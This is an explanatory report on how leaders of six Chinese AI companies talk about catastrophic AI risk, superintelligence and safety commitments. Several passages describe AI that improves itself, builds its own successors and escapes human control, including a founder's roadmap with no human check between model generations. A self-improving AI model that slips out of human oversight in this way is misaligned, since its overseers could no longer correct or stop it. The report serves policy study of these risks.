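# What the heads of Chinese AI companies say about AI safety and international cooperation

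## The companies, their leaders and how their views become known

Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese companies that have built large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Baidu and Alibaba are internet companies founded around 2000, and the other four are start-ups founded between 2019 and 2023. Their leaders have taken positions, some detailed and some minimal, on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether Chinese and Western laboratories should work together. These views matter outside China because developers in many countries run the models these companies release, and because any plan to slow AI development has to account for what Chinese companies would do.

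### Terms

Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control of it. The term excludes lesser harms such as job losses, fraud and harmful content. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and a speech on AI *anquan* may deal with catastrophic risk or with any of these lesser harms. Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese word can also describe a skidding car, so it does not show on its own what a speaker means.

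A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but speakers set the threshold differently, so two founders who both promise AGI may mean different things.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If a company publishes them, a practice known as open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back. Chinese speakers usually call this "open source" (*kaiyuan*, 开源), although the company may keep its training data and code private. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

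### The six companies

Robin Li co-founded Baidu and is its chairman and chief executive. Alibaba's main speakers are Joe Tsai, the chairman, and Eddie Wu, who became chief executive in 2023. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI and Knowledge Atlas Technology, is led by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, but its founder, Tang Jie, sets out its philosophy. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua University and started the company with state backing, according to Business Standard. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax after a career at the computer-vision company SenseTime. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI.

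Liang Wenfeng came to AI from quantitative trading. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, owns DeepSeek, which took no outside money until it closed a first round of US$7 billion in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral* (2026). The investors included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. DeepSeek raised another US$15 billion in a second round, for which talks began in July, and aims to list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Zhipu and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

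ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek has released every model since R1, its breakthrough of January 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the software. Businesses that run the models on their own machines therefore pay DeepSeek nothing, and its revenue comes from customers who buy access through the API.

| Company | Head and post | Owners and funders | What it sells | Leading model |
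|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Robin Li, chairman and chief executive (2025) | Public shareholders, New York and Hong Kong | Search advertising, cloud computing, robotaxis | Closed: Ernie 5.0 (November 2025); the older Ernie 4.5 is open |
| Alibaba | Joe Tsai, chairman; Eddie Wu, chief executive (2025) | Public shareholders, New York and Hong Kong | Online retail, cloud computing | Closed: Qwen3-Max (September 2025); most smaller Qwen models are open |
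| Zhipu | Tang Jie, founder (2026); Zhang Peng, chief executive (2025) | State backing at the start; public shareholders since January 2026 | Model access, systems for businesses and government | Open: GLM-5.2 (2026) |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive (2026) | High-Flyer, with Tencent, CATL and a state fund | API access; a free chatbot | Open: all models since R1 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive (2025) | Public shareholders since January 2026 | Companion and video apps, API access | Open: M2 (October 2025) |
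| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, founder and chief executive (2025) | Venture investors, Alibaba among them | AI software for businesses | None at the frontier since 2024 |

Baidu, Alibaba and MiniMax release new models every few months, so an entry from 2025 may no longer describe a company's best model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* describes Alibaba's AI services as "typically open-sourced", so its top model could still be closed.

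Unlike the other companies, 01.AI has gone from building frontier models to using other developers' models. It published the weights of its Yi-34B model in 2023 but kept its later Yi-Lightning closed. In January 2025 Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company would stop pursuing the largest models and work on smaller, cheaper ones. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. By March 2025 01.AI was selling business software that ran on DeepSeek's models. Lee therefore has less to lose than Liang or Tang from a rule that restricts training.

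### Kinds of record

A statement's value as evidence depends on its intended audience and on the penalties the speaker would face if it were false. The penalties are highest for a listing document, the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the public. Directors of a company that lists in Hong Kong face civil and criminal liability for untrue statements in the prospectus, so its figures and its account of who owns what deserve more trust than anything said on a stage. The prospectus is much less reliable as evidence of what a company's leaders believe, because lawyers draft the chapter on risk factors and include any risk whose omission might later bring a lawsuit. A paragraph there about AI escaping human control would show that the lawyers thought it prudent to include one, but the founder might never have considered the matter.

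Signed statements have an exact text and a date, but the signatory seldom chose the wording and may have signed because competitors did or because an official asked. The statements are most useful later, when anyone can compare a promise, such as those AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, with what the company did afterwards.

Government bodies help organise the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai every July, and officials sit in the audience. Each speaker chooses a subject and prepares a text, so the speeches are good evidence of what a company wants officials and customers to hear, though they commit it to little. An interview can reveal more, because a journalist may ask about something the speaker would not have raised, and if the speaker refuses to answer, readers at least know what the question was.

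Staff memos and investor meetings seem more candid because they aren't addressed to the public. Employees can check a memo's claims about the company's work against what they see every day, and investors can walk away if they catch a founder giving a false revenue figure. But neither group can check a claim about what the founder believes or when AGI will arrive. Memos may not stay private, either. Tang's 2026 memo, in which he argued that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible, reached both Bloomberg News and LatePost. Business Standard places the memo after a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, and Zhipu had also announced a US$4 billion share sale. A founder who writes to his whole staff at such a time must expect outsiders to read the memo.

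Politics affects every kind of record, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, gives a sensible account of how. Prudent people in China do not voice beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. When the leadership has not yet settled its view, experts have considerable leeway, and what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think. The essay adds that they may also speak out of vanity, wanting to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists, or for commercial reasons: Zhang Bo, one of the three, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards. Most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted in English, so it rejects the idea that Chinese talk of AI risk is mainly a show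 for foreigners.

That last argument also applies to company heads, so the language and place of each speech are worth noting. But company heads have less leeway than professors. A chief executive who misjudges the official mood risks his standing, as a professor does, and also the approvals, contracts and share price on which other people's jobs depend.

### The Liang transcript

Liang rarely speaks in public. The fullest published account of his thinking used to be two interviews with Anyong (暗涌), a publication of the business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. In July 2026, a much longer text began to circulate, supposedly the transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May.

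Yao (姚, 2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, examined the document, a 42-page PDF with a compilation date of 16 July. According to a note in the PDF, speech-recognition software transcribed an audio file of about 3 hours 44 minutes, "deepseek 0520.m4a", and an AI system then edited the text. The note adds that the text does not distinguish between speakers, that names and numbers may be wrong, and that the recording should prevail in case of doubt. Yao searched Chinese and foreign sites for the recording and found none. The technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), printed the text on 23 July, warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that Huxiu had not heard the audio.

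There are good reasons to think the meeting took place. On 22 May, two months before the leak, Bloomberg Law reported that Liang had reaffirmed his commitment to open source and to AGI in at least one investor meeting, and Yao notes that this matches the leak. Phoenix Finance (凤凰网财经), in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), reported that fragments had been passing around AI and investment circles for a month, so some would have been circulating before anyone compiled the PDF. The strongest support comes from Li and Wen (李 and 温, 2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a National Business Daily report in which an institution that had invested in DeepSeek said that the meeting was held in May and that the content was genuine.

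The report does not name that institution, and investors had an interest in the story because DeepSeek was raising its second round at the time. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？* mentions speculation in China that backers spread the text to drum up enthusiasm. That theory does not fit well with DeepSeek's next step, which was to tell would-be investors that it was suspending the round. It did so partly because Liang was frustrated by the coverage of his comments, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either. Liang's frustration suggests that the leak was real, though a garbled version might have frustrated him just as much.

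DeepSeek did not reply to National Business Daily's questions. In *Low profile, high AI ambition*, published in the South China Morning Post on 26 July, Feng (2026) wrote that the company had not officially confirmed the document. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed on 22 October, but relied on the South China Morning Post's reporting rather than a new answer from the company.

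Even if the recording is genuine, Liang's exact words are uncertain because the published versions differ. In Huxiu's text, Liang tells a story about cutting the price of a model called "DDCP", a name that Yao suspects is a recognition error; in Phoenix Finance's version, the model is DeepSeek V4. Huxiu's text also includes a remark by Liang that Zhipu's openness feels forced, which the National Business Daily version omits. The versions also differ in a passage that matters for AI safety, about what happens once AI systems can develop their own successors. National Business Daily prints the word "singularity" (奇点) and Phoenix Finance "gradual singularity", while Jinrongjie (金融界), in *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), summarises the passage as a phase of gradual breakthroughs. These wordings give different impressions of how abrupt a change Liang expects.

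Attribution is also more certain in some parts of the transcript than in others. National Business Daily reported that Liang lectured for two and a half hours, then took questions for about an hour. There is little doubt about who is speaking in the lecture, but in the question session an editor working from the PDF had to infer from context where an investor stopped and Liang began. The transcript is therefore decent evidence for the arguments Liang develops at length, particularly those on open source and AGI that Bloomberg Law had already reported. It is poor evidence for a single phrase or figure, and even poorer evidence that he didn't mention something, because an AI editor may have removed a passing remark.

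### Sorting statements on risk, and the problem of silence

Statements about AI fall into four groups according to how they treat its dangers. Some name catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could kill on a mass scale or escape human control. Some name only other harms, such as fraud, unemployment or false content. Some play risk down, including those that mention loss of control only to dismiss it. The last group, silence, covers cases where a speaker discusses the future of AI at some length, or answers questions about it, without mentioning danger. A speech that mentions both extinction and job losses counts as naming catastrophic risk, however brief the mention of extinction. The labels apply to statements rather than people, because a founder may warn of disaster one year and dismiss the subject the next. Only statements by a founder, chair or chief executive count as the company head's.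 Researchers who speak at conferences speak for themselves unless they say otherwise.

Silence is the hardest of these to interpret. It is evidence that someone is unworried only to the extent that a worried person in the same position would have spoken up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks a certain founder is equally likely to be worried or unworried about catastrophe. If 80% of worried founders and 95% of unworried ones would keep quiet about it in a product speech, his silence lowers the probability that he is worried only slightly, from 50% to about 46%. If an interviewer had asked him directly, and only 30% of worried founders but still 95% of unworried ones would have kept quiet, the same silence would lower it to 24%.

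Most silences by Chinese company heads reveal little about their views. Liang has given few interviews, so there have been few chances to ask him. Lawyers advise founders preparing for a stock-market listing to say less, and Liang's experience in July 2026 gave them little reason to be frank, even in a closed meeting. The political caution that Logogram describes also discourages them from speaking, especially on questions where officials have already taken a position. Some company heads only seem silent because foreigners miss what they say. A remark made in Chinese at a domestic event may never appear in English, and Logogram criticizes people who do not read Chinese for sometimes assuming that the country has no discussion of AI risk at all.

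## What company heads say about catastrophic risk

Of the six company heads, Zhang Peng of Zhipu has the strongest documented position on catastrophic risk. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. A month earlier, Eddie Wu had called superintelligence Alibaba's ultimate goal, and in the leaked transcript Liang Wenfeng tells investors that he wants DeepSeek's models to develop their own successors. All three take seriously the idea that AI may surpass the people who build it, but Wu and Liang present this as a goal. There is too little evidence to say where the heads of Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI stand.

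### Zhipu

The open letter that Zhang signed calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, lists who had signed at nine leading AI companies. Zhang was the only chief executive among them who had. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, none of them from the companies' leadership. Nobody had signed at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral.

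Under the letter, the ban on superintelligence could be lifted only if the technology can be controlled, so Zhang's signature counts as naming catastrophic risk. Signing a letter is easier, though, than defending the idea in a speech. The ban would also not affect Zhipu for now, because its current models fall well short of superintelligence, but Zhang accepted a principle that could one day stop his own company.

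The Future of Life Institute has an interest in advertising prominent signatures on its own letter, but it is well placed to know who signed. Zhang also signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

Evidence about Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, is less exact. According to the Future of Life Institute, both he and Zhang have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, which means making sure they pursue the goals people intend. The institute does not quote either man or say where they acknowledged this. Its summer 2025 index already included the acknowledgement, so they must have made it before then. The paraphrase shows that Tang has treated the subject as a real one, but not how likely he thinks a disaster is or whether he would slow Zhipu's work to avoid one.

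The institute adds that Zhipu's corporate communications do not discuss extreme risks. A chief executive might have ordinary reasons to sign a letter that his company never mentions. Zhipu's business and government customers have little wish to read about extinction in a product announcement, and few of them see an open letter organised by a foreign nonprofit.

The institute's summer 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June, lists no statement by Zhang or Tang on extreme risk after October 2025. They may have been cautious about speaking around the time of Zhipu's stock-market listing in January 2026, or the institute may have missed a speech given in Chinese.

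### Alibaba

On 24 September 2025, at Alibaba's annual technology event, the Apsara Conference, Wu divided the path to superintelligence into three stages, according to the journalist Li (2025) in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*. In the first, AI learns from the knowledge people have put online. In the second, which Wu believes the industry has now reached, AI assists people by using software tools and writing programs. In the third, self-iteration, AI improves itself. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) adds that in this last stage AI connects to raw data from the physical world, learns from it without help and ultimately surpasses people.

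Wu regards AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. Alibaba's ultimate goal, in his words, is a system that can "iterate on itself and comprehensively surpass humans" (能自我迭代、全面超越人类). According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he expects AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". Alibaba is planning for this, and Wu said that by 2032 its data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

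Wu discussed superintelligence before a large audience and committed Alibaba to it. The blogger afraw (2025), who watched the speech, argues in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* that such talk was new for a Chinese company of Alibaba's size. Heads of big Chinese technology companies, afraw writes, like to speak of "empowering thousands of industries" and rarely speak of AI surpassing people.

The reported parts of the speech contain no warning, so it belongs provisionally with the statements that don't mention catastrophic risk. Leaving risk out of a speech at a product event normally reveals little about the speaker's views, but Wu chose superintelligence as his theme and described a stage in which AI improves itself and overtakes its makers. A speaker worried about losing control could easily have said so there. The omission is therefore some evidence that Wu is unconcerned, though far from proof.

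He was just as positive six weeks later at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. At the opening ceremony, he said that AI's potential to liberate "both productivity and humanity itself" would surpass all expectations, according to *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Wu also said he was fully confident that China would reach the government's 2030 target of more than 90% of users adopting AI agents and similar applications.

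The Future of Life Institute writes only one sentence about Alibaba, saying that the company and its leaders rarely engage publicly with extreme risk. It does not quote Wu or the chairman, Joe Tsai, or discuss the Apsara speech. The speech is consistent with that assessment, because Wu talked at length about superintelligence but, as far as the reports show, did not mention extreme risk.

### Liang Wenfeng on AI that improves itself

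Liang's roadmap resembles Wu's, but Liang explains the steps more fully. In 虎嗅网's long Chinese text of the investor meeting, he describes AI progress as a staircase where each step depends on the ones below. Language models came first. In 2025 developers added chains of thought, which let a model reason in writing before it answers, and in 2026 they are working on agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

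The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Liang compares it to a new employee spending two months getting to know a company. An employee who is then told to fetch "young Wang" knows who that is and where to look, whereas a current model needs all of this background in every request. Liang says a model that could learn continually would be able to do everything people can do, including AI research, and would develop its own next version. The last step, in his account, is robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

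Liang calls the stage at which AI improves itself a "singularity" (奇点), then takes the word back. He says people use it out of habit because early prophets expected a sudden break, but the change will be continuous and may take a long time. This explains much of the disagreement between the published versions, since an editor could keep either the word or the correction. In the question session, an investor asked whether there would be no critical point. According to the translation by Momentum Works (2026), which publishes analysis of Asia's digital economy, Liang agreed that there would be none but added that progress would be non-linear, because AI can speed up research on AI.

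Self-improvement is also a practical aim for DeepSeek. Liang wants each new model to help DeepSeek's own researchers first, so that they can build the next one sooner, and he considers this the fastest way to AGI. The models currently work alongside people, but later they would need less help. Liang puts robotics last because self-improving models could by then develop it without DeepSeek's staff. He gives no dates, and he says nobody has yet found a method of continual learning that works.

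In this account, Liang mentions neither safety nor loss of control, and he uses the word "risk" (风险) only about business. He gives risk as one reason DeepSeek should recover the cost of a server within about ten months. He thinks the company's greatest risk is that its researchers might leave, and that if they stay, there is "basically no risk" that it will fail to reach AGI. He regards even hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence, as a product fault, which he says DeepSeek will fix in time but does not treat as a priority.

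Liang often speaks of restraint (克制), by which he means that DeepSeek should take a modest profit, decline to fight other companies for users and work on few things at once. He recommends this because he thinks it makes DeepSeek more likely to build AGI. It places no limit on what the company builds, so it is not a commitment to hold back a dangerous system.

Other AI companies have linked self-improvement with danger. In November 2025 OpenAI suggested that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. It added, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. Liang's roadmap has no step at which people would check a model before letting it build the next one. Liang's attitude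 also exists outside China. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has praised recursive self-improvement for the speed it could bring, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The investors asked Liang several questions about self-improving AI that gave him a chance to mention danger. He did not mention it, and none of them asked whether such a system might be dangerous. One investor asked about the technical obstacles to recursive improvement, and another asked whether models that train themselves could go beyond everything humans know. Liang said they could, and cited a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that no human player had made before. A third asked whether human taste and intuition would still matter once AI could evolve by itself, and Liang replied that AI already had enough of both.

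This silence is modest evidence about Liang's priorities and weaker evidence about his beliefs. He was speaking to current and potential investors, so even if he feared a catastrophe, he would have had good reason not to dwell on it. The AI editing of the transcript matters less here, because it is unlikely to have removed a whole stage of the roadmap. If the transcript is broadly genuine, Liang did not think his investors needed to hear about the problem of controlling a self-improving model when he explained how DeepSeek would reach AGI.

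### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

The best-known warning from DeepSeek came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher who does not head the company. He spoke on 7 November 2025 in Wuzhen, at the government-organised conference where Wu had praised AI's power to liberate humanity. Chen shared the stage with founders from five other Hangzhou companies, which the Chinese press groups with DeepSeek as the Six Little Dragons. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* gives his remarks in English under the name Victor Chen.

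When the moderator asked how open models could help AI benefit society, Chen gave a forecast in three periods. For the next three to five years, he said, people and AI would enjoy a honeymoon, because AI would help people do their jobs but could not yet do many jobs alone. Technology companies should act as evangelists in this period and spread AI cheaply. In five to ten years AI would begin to replace workers, and companies should become whistleblowers who tell the public which jobs and skills will lose their value first. In ten to twenty years AI might replace most jobs and shake the social order, and companies should act as "guardians of humanity". At a minimum, he said, they would have to protect human safety and help reshape society.

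Chen, who called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society, expected AI to be worse than the Industrial Revolution. He argued that the machines of that period were tools and people remained the only intelligent agents, so new jobs appeared as old ones vanished. AI developers, by contrast, are inventing intelligence itself, and the result could become smarter than people and an actor in society in its own right. He did not think anyone could stop this, because some company would always press ahead. A company that wants exceptional profits from AI has to capture the value it creates by replacing human labour, so by his argument commercial success would bring mass unemployment.

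Xinhua's report on Chen's speech, by Shen and colleagues, gave it a more cheerful ending. It quoted the line about guardians but added that Chen remained optimistic, because some jobs would vanish while others emerged, productivity would rise and humanity would keep its "unshakable role as the center of wisdom". In the transcript, Chen says almost exactly this about the Industrial Revolution, just before he explains why AI is different. Xinhua therefore seems to have presented his remarks about the Industrial Revolution as his conclusion about AI, whether by mistake or on purpose.

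Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively* supports the pessimistic version, quoting Chen as taking a negative view of AI's effect on society. The transcript has its own error. It attributes a remark about empowering ordinary people to Chen in the middle of a speech by the games developer Feng Ji, and Xinhua credits Feng with that point. This does not affect the long answer on jobs, which directly follows the moderator's question to Chen.

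Gizmodo also wrote in its headline that "DeepSeek's leadership" was fretting about AI, but the article describes Chen as a senior researcher, and nothing in his remarks shows that Liang agrees with him. Six months later, Liang told investors that an AI able to learn like a new employee could replace people everywhere, though the software partly garbled the sentence. He offered this as a measure of progress and did not mention unemployment. The two men may also expect different kinds of change. Chen said at Wuzhen that progress becomes discontinuous once AI crosses certain thresholds, while Liang stressed continuity.

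Chen's remarks belong with the statements about harms other than catastrophe. He comes close to catastrophic risk when he says that AI may become smarter than people and that companies must protect human safety. But he does not say that people might lose control of AI or die because of it, and the shock he describes in detail is the end of paid work. He raised the subject without being asked directly about risk, at an official event where Wu and other executives were celebrating AI, which makes it more likely that the worry was his own. His remarks at least show that speakers at a government-organised conference in 2025 could predict serious social harm from AI.

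### Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Robin Li, Yan Junjie and Kai-Fu Lee cannot be firmly classified. The Future of Life Institute's index does not cover their companies, so it does not assess how they communicate about extreme risk. This gap is not evidence that they have been silent on the subject.

Lee's public dialogue of 4 February 2026 shows why the distinction is necessary. He spoke with Jiang Changjian, a professor, at an AI gala for the Spring Festival. The Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026) describes the subjects as trends in AI and the skills that young people will need. An executive is unlikely to bring up human extinction at a holiday programme for a general audience, so even if Lee said nothing about danger there, his silence would be very weak evidence of his views on it.

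### An outside measure of what leaders say

The Future of Life Institute is the main outside body to compare what the leaders of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba say about extreme risk with what their Western counterparts say. For one indicator in its index, the institute assesses whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the matter on their own initiative, with evidence and analysis. It considers how often they speak and how specific and prominent their statements are. It counts blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed letters as evidence, but excludes technical papers, model cards (the documents that describe a model at its release) and formal safety frameworks because other indicators cover them.

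The institute's staff collect this material from public sources, and seven outside experts then grade each company on a group of related indicators. One of the seven is Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute also sends the companies a survey, which Zhipu answered and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. That difference matters little for this indicator, because 16 of the 34 questions deal with whistleblowing and the rest with outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. What the institute reports about leaders' speeches therefore depends mostly on what its staff found.

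The entries on the Chinese companies contain little about what their heads say on catastrophic risk. The DeepSeek entry relies on English-language reports from Reuters and the South China Morning Post, and the Alibaba entry cites no statements. By contrast, the Anthropic entry quotes essays, interviews and testimony by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. Part of this gap must reflect how much the company heads say publicly, since Amodei publishes long essays on the subject and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public. Part of it may come from the language barrier that Logogram warns about.

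The institute concludes that DeepSeek and its leadership do not discuss extreme risks, though it sees a little more engagement from the company's researchers and policy staff. Its examples are Chen's speech and a talk about ethical guardrails that DeepSeek's head of AI governance gave at an open-source conference in September 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval". If Liang needs permission to talk to journalists, his public silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. The investor meeting is better evidence because he was speaking privately. The institute could not use the transcript, which began to circulate in July, because it had stopped collecting evidence in early June.

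The indicator's definition of catastrophe is also broader than the one used here. It includes "societal-scale disruption" as well as mass death and existential risk, and mass unemployment could qualify as such disruption. This helps explain why the institute presents Chen's speech about jobs as a sign that DeepSeek's staff are engaging with existential risk. The entry contains no example of anyone at DeepSeek warning that AI could cause mass death or escape human control.

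Zhang has warned about superintelligence, and the institute has found the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly quiet. Its entries for the three Chinese companies do not record anyone dismissing the danger. By contrast, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and believes that large companies use them to win rules that keep smaller competitors out.

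### Ordinary harms and changes of position

Zhang, Wu and Liang do not talk about unemployment or fraud in place of catastrophe, though doing so could make them seem responsible without alarming anyone. Zhang signed a letter about superintelligence. In their recorded remarks, Wu and Liang mention neither ordinary harms nor catastrophic ones, even when they discuss work. Wu promised that AGI would free people from 80% of routine tasks, and Liang used the replacement of employees to show how capable a model would have to be. Chen, who is not a company head, saw the replacement of workers as a threat to the social order. Among the speakers from these companies, only he talks about job losses instead of loss of control.

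There is no clear case of a company head changing his mind. Zhang had acknowledged existential risk by the summer of 2025 and endorsed a ban on superintelligence that October, so his position became firmer but did not reverse. Wu was as optimistic in November 2025 as in September, but six weeks is too short to show much. The only evidence for Tang is one undated paraphrase, and the only evidence for Liang is one meeting.

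The Future of Life Institute wrote in the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index that DeepSeek's researchers and policy teams were "increasingly engaging" with existential risk. The following summer, it softened this to "a little more" and gave no new example.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Strongest statement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | October 2025, open letter | Signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable | Names catastrophic risk |
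| Tang Jie, Zhipu | By summer 2025, setting unknown | Acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, in the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase | Names catastrophic risk |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | 24 September 2025, Apsara Conference | Alibaba's goal is AI that improves itself and surpasses people | Silence (provisional) |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 20 May 2026, investor meeting (unconfirmed transcript) | AI will gradually come to develop its own successors | Silence |
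| Chen Deli, DeepSeek (researcher, not head) | 7 November 2025, World Internet Conference | AI may replace most jobs, and companies should act as "guardians of humanity" | Names other harms |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba; Robin Li, Baidu; Yan Junjie, MiniMax; Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | – | – | Unclassified for lack of evidence |

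## The safety commitments they signed and what the companies did next

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have promised in writing to stop work on a model if they cannot make it safe enough. They made this promise by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All six companies endorsed a set of Chinese commitments that December, but outside analysts have not reported a promise to stop among them. Under the Seoul commitments, the three companies also promised to publish a safety framework explaining which dangers they test for and how they would respond. At the latest checks, none of them had published one.

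### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which begins with risk assessment. Companies commit to checking their frontier models for severe risks before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

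The company then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it chose them, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and monitors how close each model comes to them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or better protecting unreleased weights against theft.

The company must decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may keep developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

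The other clauses, on accountability, commit companies to assign staff and money to the work, tell the public how they are carrying it out, and explain what part governments, academics and others play in checking them. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should share those with their home government or another trusted body. The framework was due before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

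OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of such a document. The April 2025 version, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of several dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches High needs tighter security and safeguards against misuse, and at Critical the required measures include halting development. OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.5 as High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk.

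The Seoul commitments carry no penalties, and each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Each company also promised to publish its framework. Unless it does, outsiders don't know where the thresholds are and can't tell whether the company has kept its promise to stop. The decision to release a model matters more for companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which publish their weights and so cannot recall a model.

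### The three Chinese signatories

Zhipu signed the commitments on 21 May 2024, the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. These included MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek never joined.

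Zhipu had almost nine months to write a framework before the deadline, the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit opened, so they could hardly have met the deadline unless they had already written something. They could still have published a framework afterwards.

01.AI's promise may also have covered little of its planned work. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and 01.AI had announced its retreat from the largest models in January 2025, a month before it signed. Its failure to publish a framework is therefore less serious than that of Zhipu or MiniMax, which have kept building large models.

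Zhipu's head, Zhang Peng, later signed the open letter against superintelligence, so both he and the company have accepted that some AI systems should not be built until they are safe. Zhipu has still not published any account of how it would recognise such a system.

### The Chinese commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the safety commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They included all six companies, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek. The AIIA is a trade association with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

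The signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, for example through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect data, secure the hardware and software that AI runs on, be more transparent, accept outside oversight, and research frontier AI safety. Concordia AI considers the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety by then.

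*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the commitments. Companies agree to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing models throughout their life cycle, including with "alignment checks". They also agree to have a procedure for managing vulnerabilities and other risks, and to fix problems promptly.

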